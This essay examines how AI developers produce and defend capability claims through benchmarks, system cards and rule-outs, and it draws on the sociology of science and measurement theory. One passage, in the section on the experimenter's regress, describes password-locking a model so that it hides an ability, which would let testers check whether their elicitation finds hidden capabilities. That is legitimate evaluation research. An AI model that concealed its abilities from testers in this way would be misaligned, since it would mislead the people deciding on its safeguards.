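# How AI developers produce, contest and stabilise claims about what their models can do

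## What a capability claim is and how it is made

A capability claim is a statement that an AI model can, or cannot, do a certain kind of task, based on a test or observation. Most of these claims come from developers, the companies that train and release large AI models. These models learn from very large collections of text, code and images, and nobody can tell from a model's design what it will be able to do, so developers have to test it. They publish some of the results when they release the model. Customers use these results to compare products, and regulators have begun to rely on them too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, notes that the European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models carry systemic risks.

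A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. SWE-bench Pro, for example, consists of problems from actively maintained software projects, and a model's score is the share it solves. Any such score can mislead in two ways. The test may have low construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. A model might solve these problems and still be a poor programmer. There may also be contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which can raise the score above what the model would get on new problems.

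Developers also use red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately probe a model for harmful abilities or failures. Findings of both sorts go into a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safety findings at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which the American developer released that July, runs to more than 190 pages. The announcement of a model is far shorter, and most people will encounter the claims there.

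### Three kinds of claim

"M got 62% on test B" is a report of a score from particular runs of a particular program, which anyone with the model, the tasks and the procedure could repeat. "M can do research mathematics" is a claim about an ability. No single run can settle this claim, because it covers problems nobody has tried yet and depends on what people take research mathematics to be. "M does not reach level L" is a decision about a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards.

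A developer's claim about a model's ability can go further than the scores published with it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the model, calls Astra the world's most intelligent model and the best for software engineering to date. In the announcement's own tables, Astra scores 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests, and three Anthropic models score higher, up to 65.7. At least one Anthropic model also beats Astra in three of the six coding rows, by 0.2 to 1.1 points. OpenAI could fairly answer that Astra leads on most of the other tests listed, but "most intelligent" is then a judgement about the balance of many scores, made by the company that sells the model.

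Developers also have to weigh evidence when they decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, and the decision has consequences for the company itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) places Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous abilities. Once OpenAI judged that Astra might reach that level, it tightened its controls on the model, even for use by its own staff. A developer that decides a model has not reached a threshold needs to argue for that conclusion, and this argument is called a rule-out. Anthropic made one for Opus 5 on whether the model could stand in for the few experts who are able to develop new chemical or biological weapons. On the automated tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers its stronger model in this field, and slightly better on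 some. Anthropic still concluded that Opus 5 had not reached the threshold, partly because of a trial in which each model had to plan a protein-design campaign. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, while neither of two runs of an early version of Opus 5 finished the job.

Testers who claim that a model lacks a capability have to show that their own testing did not cause its failure, a burden that does not arise with a high score. Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model to perform as well as it can, and with too little of it they may mistake the effect of a clumsy prompt for an inability. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in which nine countries and the European Union take part, also warns of the opposite error, in which testers fit their prompts so closely to the test items that the result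 applies to nothing else.

Claims also change in kind as people repeat them. A newspaper reports M's score of 62% on B as "M can program", and a year later a company plans its hiring around that claim. A stabilised claim is one that others repeat and build on without its original conditions or doubts. Only some claims deserve that status, and a reader cannot tell which ones from their wording.

### From a test run to a published sentence

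Suppose a developer announces, "M sets a new state of the art on B, solving 62% of its tasks." The developer, the model M and the benchmark B, a set of 500 programming tasks, are fictitious, but real release documents show what happens at each step in making such a claim. Those documents mostly use "we" and seldom name the people behind a choice, so the teams described here are a likely arrangement, and companies will differ.

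Somebody first decides to test M on B. The evaluation team keeps a collection of tests and adds new ones to cover what the product teams want to know. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, describes tests as a channel between product and research teams, because they give researchers numbers to optimise against. By the time the developer runs B for the published result, the training team may have been using B, or tests much like it, to guide their work for months. In that case the 62% was hardly a first encounter with such tests, and the announcement doesn't mention this. This differs from contamination, because no answers need have entered the training data.

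The name "M" covers several programs. Developers save snapshots of a model during training and keep variants of it, such as a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. The training team provides candidates and the evaluation team chooses among them, together with the safety team where safeguards are at issue. Anthropic used the final snapshot with safeguards on, except where its card notes otherwise. For example, the scores for groups of cooperating agents come from a pre-release configuration without the safety classifiers, the filters that catch risky requests. OpenAI ran its tests in a research environment or through its programming interface and warns that ChatGPT may give slightly different output. A score can also reflect the output of two models. When Anthropic ran Claude Fable 5 on FrontierBench, a set of 74 hard technical tasks, the filters were triggered on 26% of the attempts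 and requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Evaluation engineers then need a harness, the software around a model during a test, consisting of prompts, tools, memory, retries and limits. Anthropic's guide distinguishes the evaluation harness, which gives out tasks and records and grades the results, from the agent harness, which lets a model use tools and work through many steps. According to the guide, testing an "agent" means testing the model and the agent harness together. Developers set up harnesses differently, and can have decent reasons for each choice. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the software company Cognition, penalises a model for changing more code than the task requires. Anthropic found that a short instruction to stay within the task recovered most of what Opus 5 was losing at high effort, but reported the score without it to keep the official test unchanged.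 OpenAI added a similar instruction for Astra, which brought the test closer to what its customers use, because its coding product Codex already contains one like it. OpenAI states that it did not optimise the wording for the test. Its table lists the two results side by side, 53.3 for Astra and 53.4 for Opus 5, with a footnote marking the difference in instructions.

Reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model works through before it answers, costs money, so the product team and the leadership also have an interest in it. OpenAI's scores are "the maximum at any effort". Anthropic normally uses the highest setting, but for FrontierCode it reports each model's best score, which for Opus 5 came at medium. A customer who never changes the setting may not get the 62%. Choosing the best effort level after seeing all the scores also seems to conflict with statistical advice from the International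 Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network tells evaluators to try out settings on one part of the test items and report results from another, and counts failure to do so among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. In tests for dangerous abilities, though, reporting the best score is a form of caution. For its biological tests, Anthropic reports the highest score that any snapshot reached because it wants to know the most the model can do.

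A model that solves a task once may fail it the next time, so evaluators must decide how many attempts to allow and how to combine the results. They can average over all attempts, or count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. OpenAI reports both figures for SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering: 88.0% in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. The sentence about M gives one figure without specifying which kind it is.

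The answers then have to be judged. For code, another program usually does this by running tests. For essays, proofs and research reports, it is increasingly done by a second AI model, chosen by the evaluation team and given a marking scheme. In a relatively careful example, Anthropic had a model write the marking schemes for Opus 5's solutions to the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, checked the schemes against published solutions, and had a panel of three models judge all 24 answers. Human experts graded six of the answers and agreed with the panel. On DRACO, a test of research reports, the model that the benchmark's designers had used as judge was no longer available, so Anthropic used one of its own. It warns in the card that changing the judge can move scores by 10 to 25 points, though rankings tend to stay the same. Its figures are therefore not directly comparable with the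 original ones, which a reader who sees only the percentage would have no reason to suspect.

Perhaps 20 of B's 500 tasks turn out to be faulty. The evaluation team can drop them, correct them or leave them in, and it may already know how M did on them. Anthropic left out 34 of the 200 tasks in ProgramBench, in which a model must rebuild programs from their compiled form, because the original programs failed too many of the hidden tests. Few would object to that exclusion. Corrections can also lower a model's score. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, Anthropic searched the records for answers that the model seemed to have found online and marked them wrong. Readers who see "62%" will assume that it covers every task in the benchmark.

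Calling a model "state of the art" compares it with rival models, so the evaluation team needs their scores. It can copy them from the other companies' documents, which takes little work and uses each company's own results for its model. It can also run the rival models itself, which makes the conditions equal but gives a competitor control over them. Anthropic mostly copied scores. OpenAI ran Anthropic's models itself on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, and obtained 56.4% for Opus 5, compared with 59.8% in Anthropic's own card. OpenAI says it followed the intended procedure, with one of its own models as grader and an adjustment for answer length. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that either score is a mistake. Many cells in OpenAI's tables have a dash instead of a score.

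Product and communications staff probably write the sentence itself, with approval from the leadership, who also decide which of the many results to feature. The wording can make a score sound more significant than it is. OpenAI writes that Astra "saturates" three benchmarks, which reads as a triumph, but evaluators use the word to describe a defect in the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls a benchmark saturated when it no longer distinguishes between the best models.

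Outside organisations can take part at almost any of these points. Cognition wrote, ran and scored FrontierCode. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics graded answers for Anthropic, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Opus 5's ability to attack computer networks. But Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house, and the developer writes the card.

Developers can revise a capability claim after publishing it. On 22 September 2026, nineteen days after Astra's release, OpenAI revised the HealthBench values in the system card because it had misconfigured the test. The change log records this, but anyone who had copied the old figures would have to check them against the revised card.

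### Why outsiders see so little of this

A patient reader of system cards and footnotes can recover many of these choices, as the examples show. It is harder to find out what the developer tried and dropped. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to keep complete logs and to record every setting they tried, why they discarded it and how each change affected the result. But its guidance is for outside evaluators and does not bind developers. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance that closed in March 2026, the American standards institute NIST wrote that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

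Nobody outside a developer sees the full set of tests it runs. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) catalogued the benchmarks in one year's release announcements and found that most appeared in only one developer's announcements. It considers these benchmarks unlikely to reflect the whole internal suite and describes them as a subset curated for an outside audience. Secret questions cannot leak into training data, which is a good reason to keep tests private. Anthropic trusts its biology tests from Dyno partly because Dyno has never published the sequences. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether a test is good, and they cannot tell a test withheld to protect it from one withheld because the model did badly.

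Peer review might once have supplied part of the missing scrutiny, since a referee can ask for the discarded runs or reject a comparison between results produced by different procedures. According to Baack and colleagues, developers now establish what their models can do largely through press releases and company blogs rather than reviewed papers, and these announcements largely define the state of the art for researchers as well as the public. Speed is one plausible reason. Baack and colleagues estimate that the main AI conferences take five to six months from submission deadline to publication, by which time buyers would have lost interest in a model such as Opus 5. Anthropic's card of July 2026 uses Claude Fable 5 for comparison, and by early September OpenAI was already comparing Astra with Fable 5.1.

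Researchers studying how these claims are made have to combine partial evidence. Sociologists of science and theorists of measurement have studied how test results come to be accepted as facts in other fields, and their work at least suggests where to look. Announcements and system cards record the final claims, and researchers can count which results developers chose to include. Retesting the same model under other settings helps show how much the original number depended on choices made along the way. Public disputes bring out details that nobody had volunteered. For decisions about dangerous capabilities, researchers can use developers' own frameworks and risk reports, along with findings from expert red-teaming and from trials in which people attempt a task with and without a model's help. Contracts, court files and the accounts of former employees occasionally show what money was at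 stake. Interviews and fieldwork could give the closest view of how people in meetings settle on a number and the sentence that reports it, but fieldwork, at least, requires the company's permission.

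## What the sociology of science and measurement theory predict

In the 1970s, sociologists began observing scientists at work to learn how a disputed result comes to be taken for granted. Measurement theorists, mostly in psychology and education, had already been studying what can justifiably be concluded about a person from a test score. Neither group was thinking about AI developers, but their theories imply fairly definite predictions about what should happen to developers' claims, and some of those predictions contradict each other.

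### How a claim loses its qualifiers

In *An Anthropologist Visits the Laboratory*, a chapter of *Laboratory Life* (1979), Latour and Woolgar describe a Californian laboratory that studied brain hormones. Their observer, an outsider they admit they invented, sees 25 people spend about $1.5 million a year to produce some forty papers. He can't follow the chemistry, so he sorts the sentences in the papers by their grammar.

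Latour and Woolgar distinguish five types of scientific statement. Type 1 statements are conjectures, which appear at the ends of papers and in private conversation. Type 2 statements make a claim but draw attention to the evidence for it, or to the lack of evidence. Type 3 statements keep only a lighter qualifier, such as a reference or the word "reportedly". Type 4 statements, which are common in textbooks, say flatly that A does something to B. Type 5 claims go unstated because everyone in the field already relies on them, and a newcomer who keeps asking about them seems socially inept. Latour and Woolgar call the qualifying words modalities, and argue that scientists aim to persuade colleagues to drop them.

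The fictitious score from the previous section, 62% on the programming benchmark B, could pass through the five types like this:

1. "From what we've seen so far, M might turn out to be quite a good programmer."
2. "There is some evidence that M can program. It solved 62% of B's tasks at the highest effort setting, in our own harness, but we left out 20 faulty tasks and M may have trained on similar ones."
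3. "M can program, according to its developer."
4. "M can program."
5. "With M, we can manage without a second programmer."

The percentage is gone by the third sentence, and the fifth contains no claim about M. But grammar is an imperfect guide to how firmly people believe something, as Latour and Woolgar warn. A reference can weaken a statement by reminding readers that somebody had to make it, or it can support the statement. "M scored 62%, as an outside laboratory has confirmed" is more qualified than "M scored 62%", but most readers would trust it more. A researcher who only counted hedges in system cards would misjudge such cases.

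A statement moves up the scale in large part because other people repeat it. In the laboratory, a single peak on a chart might be noise, but when the same peak appeared again under what the scientists regarded as independent conditions, they said that a substance was there. Fifty-three papers cited one of the laboratory's articles between 1974 and 1977. Of these, 31 apparently just borrowed its conclusion as a fact, and one raised doubts. Most statements never become accepted facts, but a few are built into equipment, where people rely on them without thinking about them. Similarly, when a developer has one model grade another's answers, every score depends on an earlier claim that the grader can tell a good answer from a bad one.

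This suggests that the details of the test, such as the harness, effort setting and excluded tasks, will be the first thing lost as a developer's claim moves from the system card to the announcement and then to the press. It also suggests that one repetition by outsiders will strengthen the claim more than further argument from the developer. Evidence that claims spread just as widely when they keep the details of the test would count against the theory.

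Orr and Kang (2024) describe an early example from AI research in *AI as a Sport*, a history of benchmarking. Around 1960, Highleyman and Kamentsky of Bell Labs had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards. Other laboratories asked for copies. Highleyman offered to send the set to anyone who paid for copying and postage, but warned that it was an incomplete, temporary standard that somebody should replace with a better one. People kept using it but dropped the warnings. The set was still useful for checking claims. The inventors of one recognition method had reported that it read 78.4% of hand-printed characters correctly, but when Highleyman and Kamentsky duplicated the method and ran it on their own set, they got 19.6%.

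### Did the model fail, or did the elicitation?

A gap of that size may mean that the method was never much good, that the new characters were harder to read, or that the people who repeated the work did it badly. The British sociologist Harry Collins built a theory on this kind of doubt in *Changing Order* (1985). His main case is Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland who announced in 1969 that he had detected gravitational waves with a large aluminium bar, which was supposed to vibrate very slightly as a wave went through it. *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten's seminar presentation on Collins's chapter, describes the dispute. Weber reported about seven peaks a day, which implied far more radiation than cosmologists thought possible. Six other experiments found nothing. Weber criticised all six, and some of his own critics found fault with five.

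Collins calls this difficulty the experimenter's regress. To find out whether detectable waves reach the Earth, physicists need a good detector. They would normally recognise a good detector by whether it gets the right result, but they don't yet know what the right result is.

The same circularity arises when a model fails a test for a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a computer. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have failed to elicit it. They can improve their prompts and tools and try again, but to know when they have tried hard enough, they would have to know already whether the model has the ability.

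A success is much easier to recognise. Collins also studied physicists building a type of laser, and he wrote that nobody there doubted whether a laser was working. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* uses this against him, since it shows that some replications are perfectly clear. In AI, a developer that claims M can break into a certain system can share the program M wrote for others to run, though they may still argue about whether M copied it from its training data. A developer that makes a rule-out has nothing like this to show, so we should expect the longest disputes to be about what models cannot do.

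Physicists did stop arguing about Weber. In interviews from the early 1970s, they told Collins that they judged one another's experiments partly by reputation, university size and even nationality. He concluded that they had no purely scientific criterion available. Feiten reasonably objects that people may use bad criteria even when good ones exist. By Collins's account, an unusually forceful publication by one of Weber's opponents was finally decisive. The opponent's group thought that an ordinary paper reporting no detection would have been ignored.

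In AI testing, at least three things could stop the argument in a similar way. The parties can agree in advance on a protocol that fixes the harness and the number of attempts. This works only as long as everyone accepts the protocol, and GPT-6 Astra's two very different ARC-AGI-3 scores, received on the same day from two harnesses, show how much a result can depend on that choice. A release date can also end the argument, because the company needs a decision by then and the testers stop with ideas untried. Or someone with authority, perhaps a head of safety or a government institute, can declare the evidence sufficient. Neither a deadline nor an official's approval adds to what anyone knows about the model. If Collins is right, rule-outs will become settled around deadlines and approvals more than around new data. People will also judge the same testing weak or thorough depending on whether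 they believe the model has the ability.

Allan Franklin thinks calibration offers a way out of the experimenters' regress. As Franklin (1999) summarises it in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress*, Collins holds that a correct outcome is one that a good apparatus gives, and a good apparatus is one that gives the correct outcome. Franklin replies that physicists can feed the instrument a known signal that resembles the unknown one. If it registers the known signal, its failure to register the unknown one is some evidence that the signal is absent. Some of Weber's critics, whose detectors appeared to be at least as sensitive as his, did this with electrostatic pulses and eventually persuaded him to do it too. Weber's results also had other problems. According to American Scientist, physicists who looked into his experiments concluded that his electronics were too noisy, and Nautilus mentions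 a dispute over data taken four hours apart. By 1975 physicists had agreed that his claim was unsubstantiated.

On his web page about the chapter, Collins replies that calibration need not have settled anything. Weber could have held out for longer by denying that an electrical pulse resembles a gravitational wave, and one physicist did raise that objection, arguing that the pulse acts on one end of the bar and a wave acts on all of it. Collins also denies having said that Weber's critics were irrational or that replication is impossible. According to Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, Collins thinks an agreement from outside the experiment breaks the circle, while Franklin regards calibration as a reasonable way to validate a result independently of how people interpret it.

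Franklin seems to have the stronger argument about Weber. Either side's detectors could have failed the calibration, whatever anyone believed about the waves. But he also argues that the gravitational-wave case is atypical, because in most physics experiments nobody seriously doubts that the known signal is a good stand-in for the one being sought. AI testers have more reason to doubt their stand-ins. They could take a model that has some ability, train it to hide the ability unless it receives a password, and see whether their usual elicitation brings it out. If it doesn't, the same effort can hardly support a claim that another model lacks such an ability. If it does, that is encouraging, though a deliberately hidden ability may be easier to bring out than one that no one knows about. Testers could also give the task to a human expert with the same tools and instructions. If the expert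 succeeded, that would at least show that the harness allows a solution.

### Resemblance and doubt

Calibration depends on a judgement that two things are alike, and so does every practical use of a test. The sociologist Trevor Pinch made this general argument about testing in a 1993 article, *Testing – One, Two, Three … Testing!* Engineers test a technology to predict how it will work in use, which they can do only if they treat the test and the use as similar. Any two situations are alike in some respects and different in others, so people have to decide which differences matter, and anyone who dislikes the result can point to another difference.

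The Netflix Prize, which Orr and Kang recount, shows what happens when the resemblance fails. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered $1 million to anyone who could make its predictions of customers' film ratings 10% more accurate. A team reached the target in 2009 with a combination of 104 algorithms, and as far as anyone knows its score was correct. But Netflix never used the winning system. The gain didn't seem worth the engineering work, and by then many customers were streaming films, so the company could see what they watched and cared less about predicting their ratings.

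Pinch's argument implies that disputes over benchmarks will often turn into disputes over how closely the tests resemble real use. A developer whose model does well will stress how closely the tasks match real work. If the same model does something alarming in a simulated network, the developer has an incentive to point out that real networks have defenders. Both arguments may be sound. Realistic tests are expensive, and a fully realistic test of a dangerous ability would be illegal.

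Donald MacKenzie, another sociologist, asked who believes such results. *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) is his history of nuclear missile guidance. The United States tested the missiles by firing them from California towards the Marshall Islands, but in a war would have fired them over the Arctic. MacKenzie found that uncertainty about a technology varies with people's distance from the work, in a pattern he called the certainty trough. The engineers who work on it directly have a good many doubts, because they know about the repairs and the awkward results. People who are committed to the programme but don't do the technical work, such as managers and military users, doubt least. Uncertainty is high again among those furthest from the work, who distrust the institution or favour a rival technology.

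The California laboratory wrote for different readers in a way that would help produce such a curve. About 5% of its papers were for lay audiences, and Latour and Woolgar note that these could help with public funding in the long run. The scientists thought that only their specialised articles contained new information.

In an AI company, evaluation engineers should therefore express more doubt about a score than sales staff or customers who have already signed contracts. Rivals and academic sceptics should also doubt it, for different reasons. A staff survey like the one Anthropic ran about Claude Opus 4.6 could check this if it also included people in sales. The differences between groups might be smaller than they were for missiles, because engineers who know where a test is weak may also own shares in the company and use the model all day, making them both close to the work and committed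 to it.

### Capabilities as constructions

*Constructing Capabilities* (Grill, 2024) applies this tradition directly to AI. One of its two proposals is to treat capabilities as contested constructions. On this view, companies present tests to convince others, and use their influence to get people to accept a favourable description of the product. Grill's example is Google's announcement of Gemini Ultra in December 2023. Google listed the model's score of 90% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, next to 86.4% for its rival from OpenAI under the heading "general", thereby presenting a multiple-choice test result as a general capability. Google could reply that MMLU was the test everyone reported at the time, and that leaving it out would have looked worse.

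Grill also proposes seeing a capability as a situated accomplishment, which a model, a user and a setting produce together. For instance, users had discovered that promising a chatbot a tip could improve its answers. On this view, there may be no single fact about what the model can do that is independent of who is using it and how. Engineers who already test an agent's model and harness together would probably not find this idea strange.

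The strongest support for Grill's view may be the history of emergence, the idea that abilities appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. Other researchers re-examined papers that reported such jumps and found that the choice of metric had helped to make the abilities look sudden. Suppose a task has ten steps and is marked correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete about 0.1% of the tasks. At 80% per step it completes 11%, and at 95% about 60%. The model improves gradually, but its score hardly moves at first and then rises sharply. This example is awkward for a thorough constructionist, though, because the researchers could show that the jump was a product of scoring only by pointing to a gradual improvement that was already there.

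Grill relies on public material such as news articles and social media, and describes the analysis as partial. This material is good evidence of how companies advertise, but weaker evidence of what their staff are trying to do when they choose a test. Supporting the claim that testing is often more about enticement than understanding would require observation inside a company.

Orr and Kang explain why scores became so persuasive. AI researchers promised too much in the 1960s, and funders lost faith in them in the 1970s. When DARPA, the American military's research agency, began to fund the field generously again in 1986, its programme manager Charles Wayne insisted on defined tasks, shared data and scoring by NIST, the standards institute. Researchers complained that it was like being back in first grade. But the scores gave officials something they could judge without being able to judge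 the research itself, and some laboratories joined in without any DARPA money. Competition became the field's usual way of finding things out. One would therefore expect developers to favour tests on which their rivals already have scores, and to keep using familiar tests for some time after their faults are well known.

Johnson (2026) goes a little further in *Measuring the Machine*, a University of Sydney doctoral thesis, arguing that benchmarks "shape what models appear to be". If "appear" refers to what people believe about models, almost anyone can agree with the claim. Benchmarks also shape what models are, because developers train models to score well on them.

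### Scores as evidence

Measurement theorists share many of these complaints but draw a different conclusion. *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) compares "reasoning" and "stereotyping" in AI with "democracy" and "ideology" in political science. Social scientists have measured such abstract and contested concepts for over fifty years. Most of the paper's authors work at Microsoft Research, so this criticism comes partly from inside the industry.

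Measurement theorists separate four levels. For the fictitious model M, the background concept is everything people might mean by programming. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, such as repairing reported faults in existing software without breaking anything else. The instrument is benchmark B with its harness and scoring rule, and the measurement is M's score of 62%. Two people who disagree about M may disagree about the definition, or they may accept the definition and disagree about whether B tests it well. Only programmers can easily judge how well B tests it, but many other people have a stake in the definition. Wallach and colleagues find that AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument without settling on a definition. Benchmarks of mathematical reasoning, for example, start from different ideas of what it is. MATH starts from the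 ability to solve problems, and FrontierMath from what AI might contribute to research. This predicts that arguments about "reasoning" will continue after everyone has accepted the scores.

The framework also includes ways to detect a bad measurement. Scores should agree with other sound measures of the same ability (convergent validity). They should not vary with things unrelated to the ability (discriminant validity). Some mathematical benchmarks fail this check because models' results correlate with how often particular numbers occur in their training data. Scores should also help predict related facts outside the test (predictive validity). This matters most for customers, who want to know how M will do next month on their own software.

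Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, put the inference into equations. The simplest theory, which nearly all AI benchmarks adopt without mentioning it, comes from the early twentieth century:

φ = θ + ε

Here φ is the observed score, θ is the true score, and ε is a random error that averages zero and has nothing to do with θ. A person who takes many equivalent tests will therefore come out at θ in the long run. Language models break the assumption about errors. They respond to the wording of a question, to settings such as the amount of randomness in their answers, and to whatever text comes before the question. For one item i, Jo and Wilson write:

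φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + εᵢ

The added terms stand for systematic shifts caused by the wording x, the settings h and the context c. Suppose M would solve 57% of B's tasks on average over all reasonable wordings, and B's wording adds five points. A developer who runs B a thousand times will get 62% every time, with a very small margin of error, and would discover the five-point shift only by changing the wording.

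Many standardised school tests use another theory, item response theory. It gives the probability of a right answer as σ(aθ − b), where θ is the candidate's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, a is how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones, and σ converts any number into a probability. Under this theory, two models that both solve 62% of B can have different abilities, depending on which tasks they missed. Other theories replace the single θ with a list of separate skills.

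Jo and Wilson applied four such theories to the same answers, from seven open-source models on eight short tasks with reworded questions. Average accuracy and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order. But one model with equal accuracy on two tasks got a lower ability estimate on the task with easier questions. Estimates of "social reasoning" rose markedly when the theory also allowed for a separate skill of world knowledge, because a lack of that knowledge could then explain some of the wrong answers. Grill could cite this as proof that the analyst's choices help to make the capability, while a realist could cite the nearly unchanged rankings. Seven models and a handful of tasks are too few to give either argument strong support.

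Many developers would say they need nothing so elaborate. Jo and Wilson discuss the view that a benchmark is an engineering aid, good enough if a team can use it to check quickly whether a recent change helped. That is a fair defence of using benchmarks inside the company, but not of citing the same score in an announcement as evidence of what the model can do.

### What would tell the views apart

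The most obvious objection to the constructionists is that models' scores on different tests tend to rise and fall together. If scores were only a way of persuading people, this would be hard to explain, because a company's publicity department can't arrange how its model will do on a test that an outsider writes next year. Jo and Wilson cite Ilić and Gignac (2024), whose work suggests a single general factor in language models' scores, similar to the one psychologists find in human intelligence tests.

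The objection refutes the crude view, but few sociologists hold it. In *Do You Believe in Reality*, Latour argues that studies of science have added reality to science and taken none away. Correlations also don't show that anyone has named the common factor correctly. Ilić and Gignac ask in their title whether they have found general intelligence or achievement. A model trained on more text and more exercises might do better on every benchmark, much as a child from a good school does better in every subject. If the same people test all the models in the same way, the correlations can't show whether the results would hold with a different user or harness, which Grill doubts.

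A better test would use new tasks, written after several models have come out by a body with no stake in them, and drawn from the kind of work the developers' claims are about. The developers, a group of critics and a neutral team would each use the published scores to predict the results, register their predictions, and then run the models in harnesses they choose. If the published scores predict well for all three teams, they carry information about the models themselves, and the measurement view has passed a hard test. If the ranking changes with the team, Grill is right that the ability belongs to the model together with the people using it. Quite possibly the teams would get the same ranking but different percentages, which would support "M is a better programmer than N" and leave "M can program" about as uncertain as before.

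Testing Collins's view against Franklin's requires a different experiment. Reviewers could read a full account of a test for a dangerous ability, with the result removed, and judge whether the elicitation was good enough. They would then learn the result. Franklin's view predicts that most of them would stand by their judgement. It would be evidence of Collins's experimenter's regress if reviewers who had expected a different result then found faults in the method.

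Neither experiment explains why people come to believe a claim. Sociologists treat that as a separate question, even when the claim is true. When physicists announced in February 2016 that they had detected gravitational waves, Collins (2016) asked in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* why nobody in the mainstream doubted it, and refused to accept "this time it is real" as an answer. For AI, researchers could track the claims that passed the test on new tasks and those that failed, and see which ones customers and journalists were repeating a year later without their conditions. If the failed claims had spread just as widely, their acceptance would owe very little to the evidence.

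## What release announcements and system cards show

Anyone can check some of these predictions by counting what appears in developers' published documents. Baack and colleagues did this for 2025 release announcements. They chose eleven developers, seven Western and four Chinese, using the leaderboard Chatbot Arena and Stanford's annual AI Index as guides. They recorded every benchmark mentioned in the main announcement of each of 139 releases and found 231. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) in only one release.

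A buyer comparing two models may therefore find few tests in common, though the 63.2% figure overstates the difficulty. If two developers report the same ten tests and each adds ten of its own, twenty of the thirty tests, or 67%, are reported by only one developer, but the buyer can still compare the models on the other ten. The figures for the most popular tests are a better guide to the overlap. AIME 2025, which comes from an American mathematics competition for school students, ranked first but appeared in only 46.8% of the announcements. If developers chose their tests independently, two announcements picked at random would both include it about 22% of the time. The fifteenth most popular test appeared in 16.0% of announcements.

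Developers also describe the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench is meant to measure coding ability, but only 53.7% of announcements presented it as a coding test. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes called it a test of reasoning, Alibaba once listed it under "text", and xAI moved it from "coding" to "cost-efficient intelligence".

In the study by Baack and colleagues, one author assigned the benchmarks to categories and the other two reviewed the result, so there is no measure of how often independent coders would have agreed. This hardly affects the 63.2% figure, which depends mostly on recognising benchmark names, but it matters more for claims about what kinds of ability developers advertise. The researchers also left out model cards and technical papers because they wanted to know what companies tell the general public. They found no benchmark for bias or for resistance to malicious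 instructions in any announcement, but developers usually put such results in the model cards.

### Stories and duller explanations

Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in announcements serve less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices", which developers use to tell a story of progress that suits their market position. But developers would report different tests even if they had no interest in telling a story, partly because new abilities need new tests. All twelve of the benchmarks for strategic planning in the sample came out in 2025, as did seven of the thirteen for using several tools together, and few developers could have adopted them by December. Old tests also become saturated, and developers won't all stop using them at the same time. The sample also includes models that produce images, audio or video, for which tests of school mathematics are irrelevant.

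Novelty can explain fewer than half of the 146 benchmarks that only one developer used. About 65 of the 231 benchmarks came out in 2025, so even if only one developer used each of those, about 81 of the 146 would be older. Saturation and differences between products might explain many of the rest, but the published totals don't show how many.

The labels are better evidence for the storytelling view, since a test measures the same thing whichever company uses it. Some of the variation is reasonable, because programming problems do require reasoning, and "text" may just be a table heading that separates written tasks from pictures. "Cost-efficient intelligence" is harder to defend as a description of what LiveCodeBench measures, and sounds more like marketing. Developers also relabel GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions made for experiments on how people could supervise a model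 whose answers they can't easily check. They mostly use it to show how much a model knows or how well it reasons, even though 90% of the questions are about chemistry or physics.

Baack and colleagues overinterpret some of their evidence. They argue that ideas about artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most things people can, shaped the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. They cite, in part, its makers' warning that a high score would not by itself suggest such a system. They count both the makers' boast and this disclaimer as support, which makes their argument difficult to refute. The exam's name is much better evidence, especially as the organisers originally planned to call it "Humanity's Last Stand".

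Baack and colleagues also report that companies are writing more of the tests. In the whole sample, 43.9% of the benchmarks' authors worked in industry and 39.0% at universities, while for benchmarks published in 2025 the shares were 49.3% and 33.0%. This may be a real trend, but the newest benchmarks in a sample drawn from release announcements would tend to lean towards industry anyway. A developer can feature its own benchmark in its next announcement, whereas a university group has to wait for developers to notice its work. Baack and colleagues acknowledge that a single year of announcements can't show trends.

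On this evidence, developers describe tests in ways that fit the story they want to tell. It is less clear that they also choose tests to fit that story. To show that, researchers would need to know which other tests a developer could have listed and how its model performed on them.

### An exam with disputed answers

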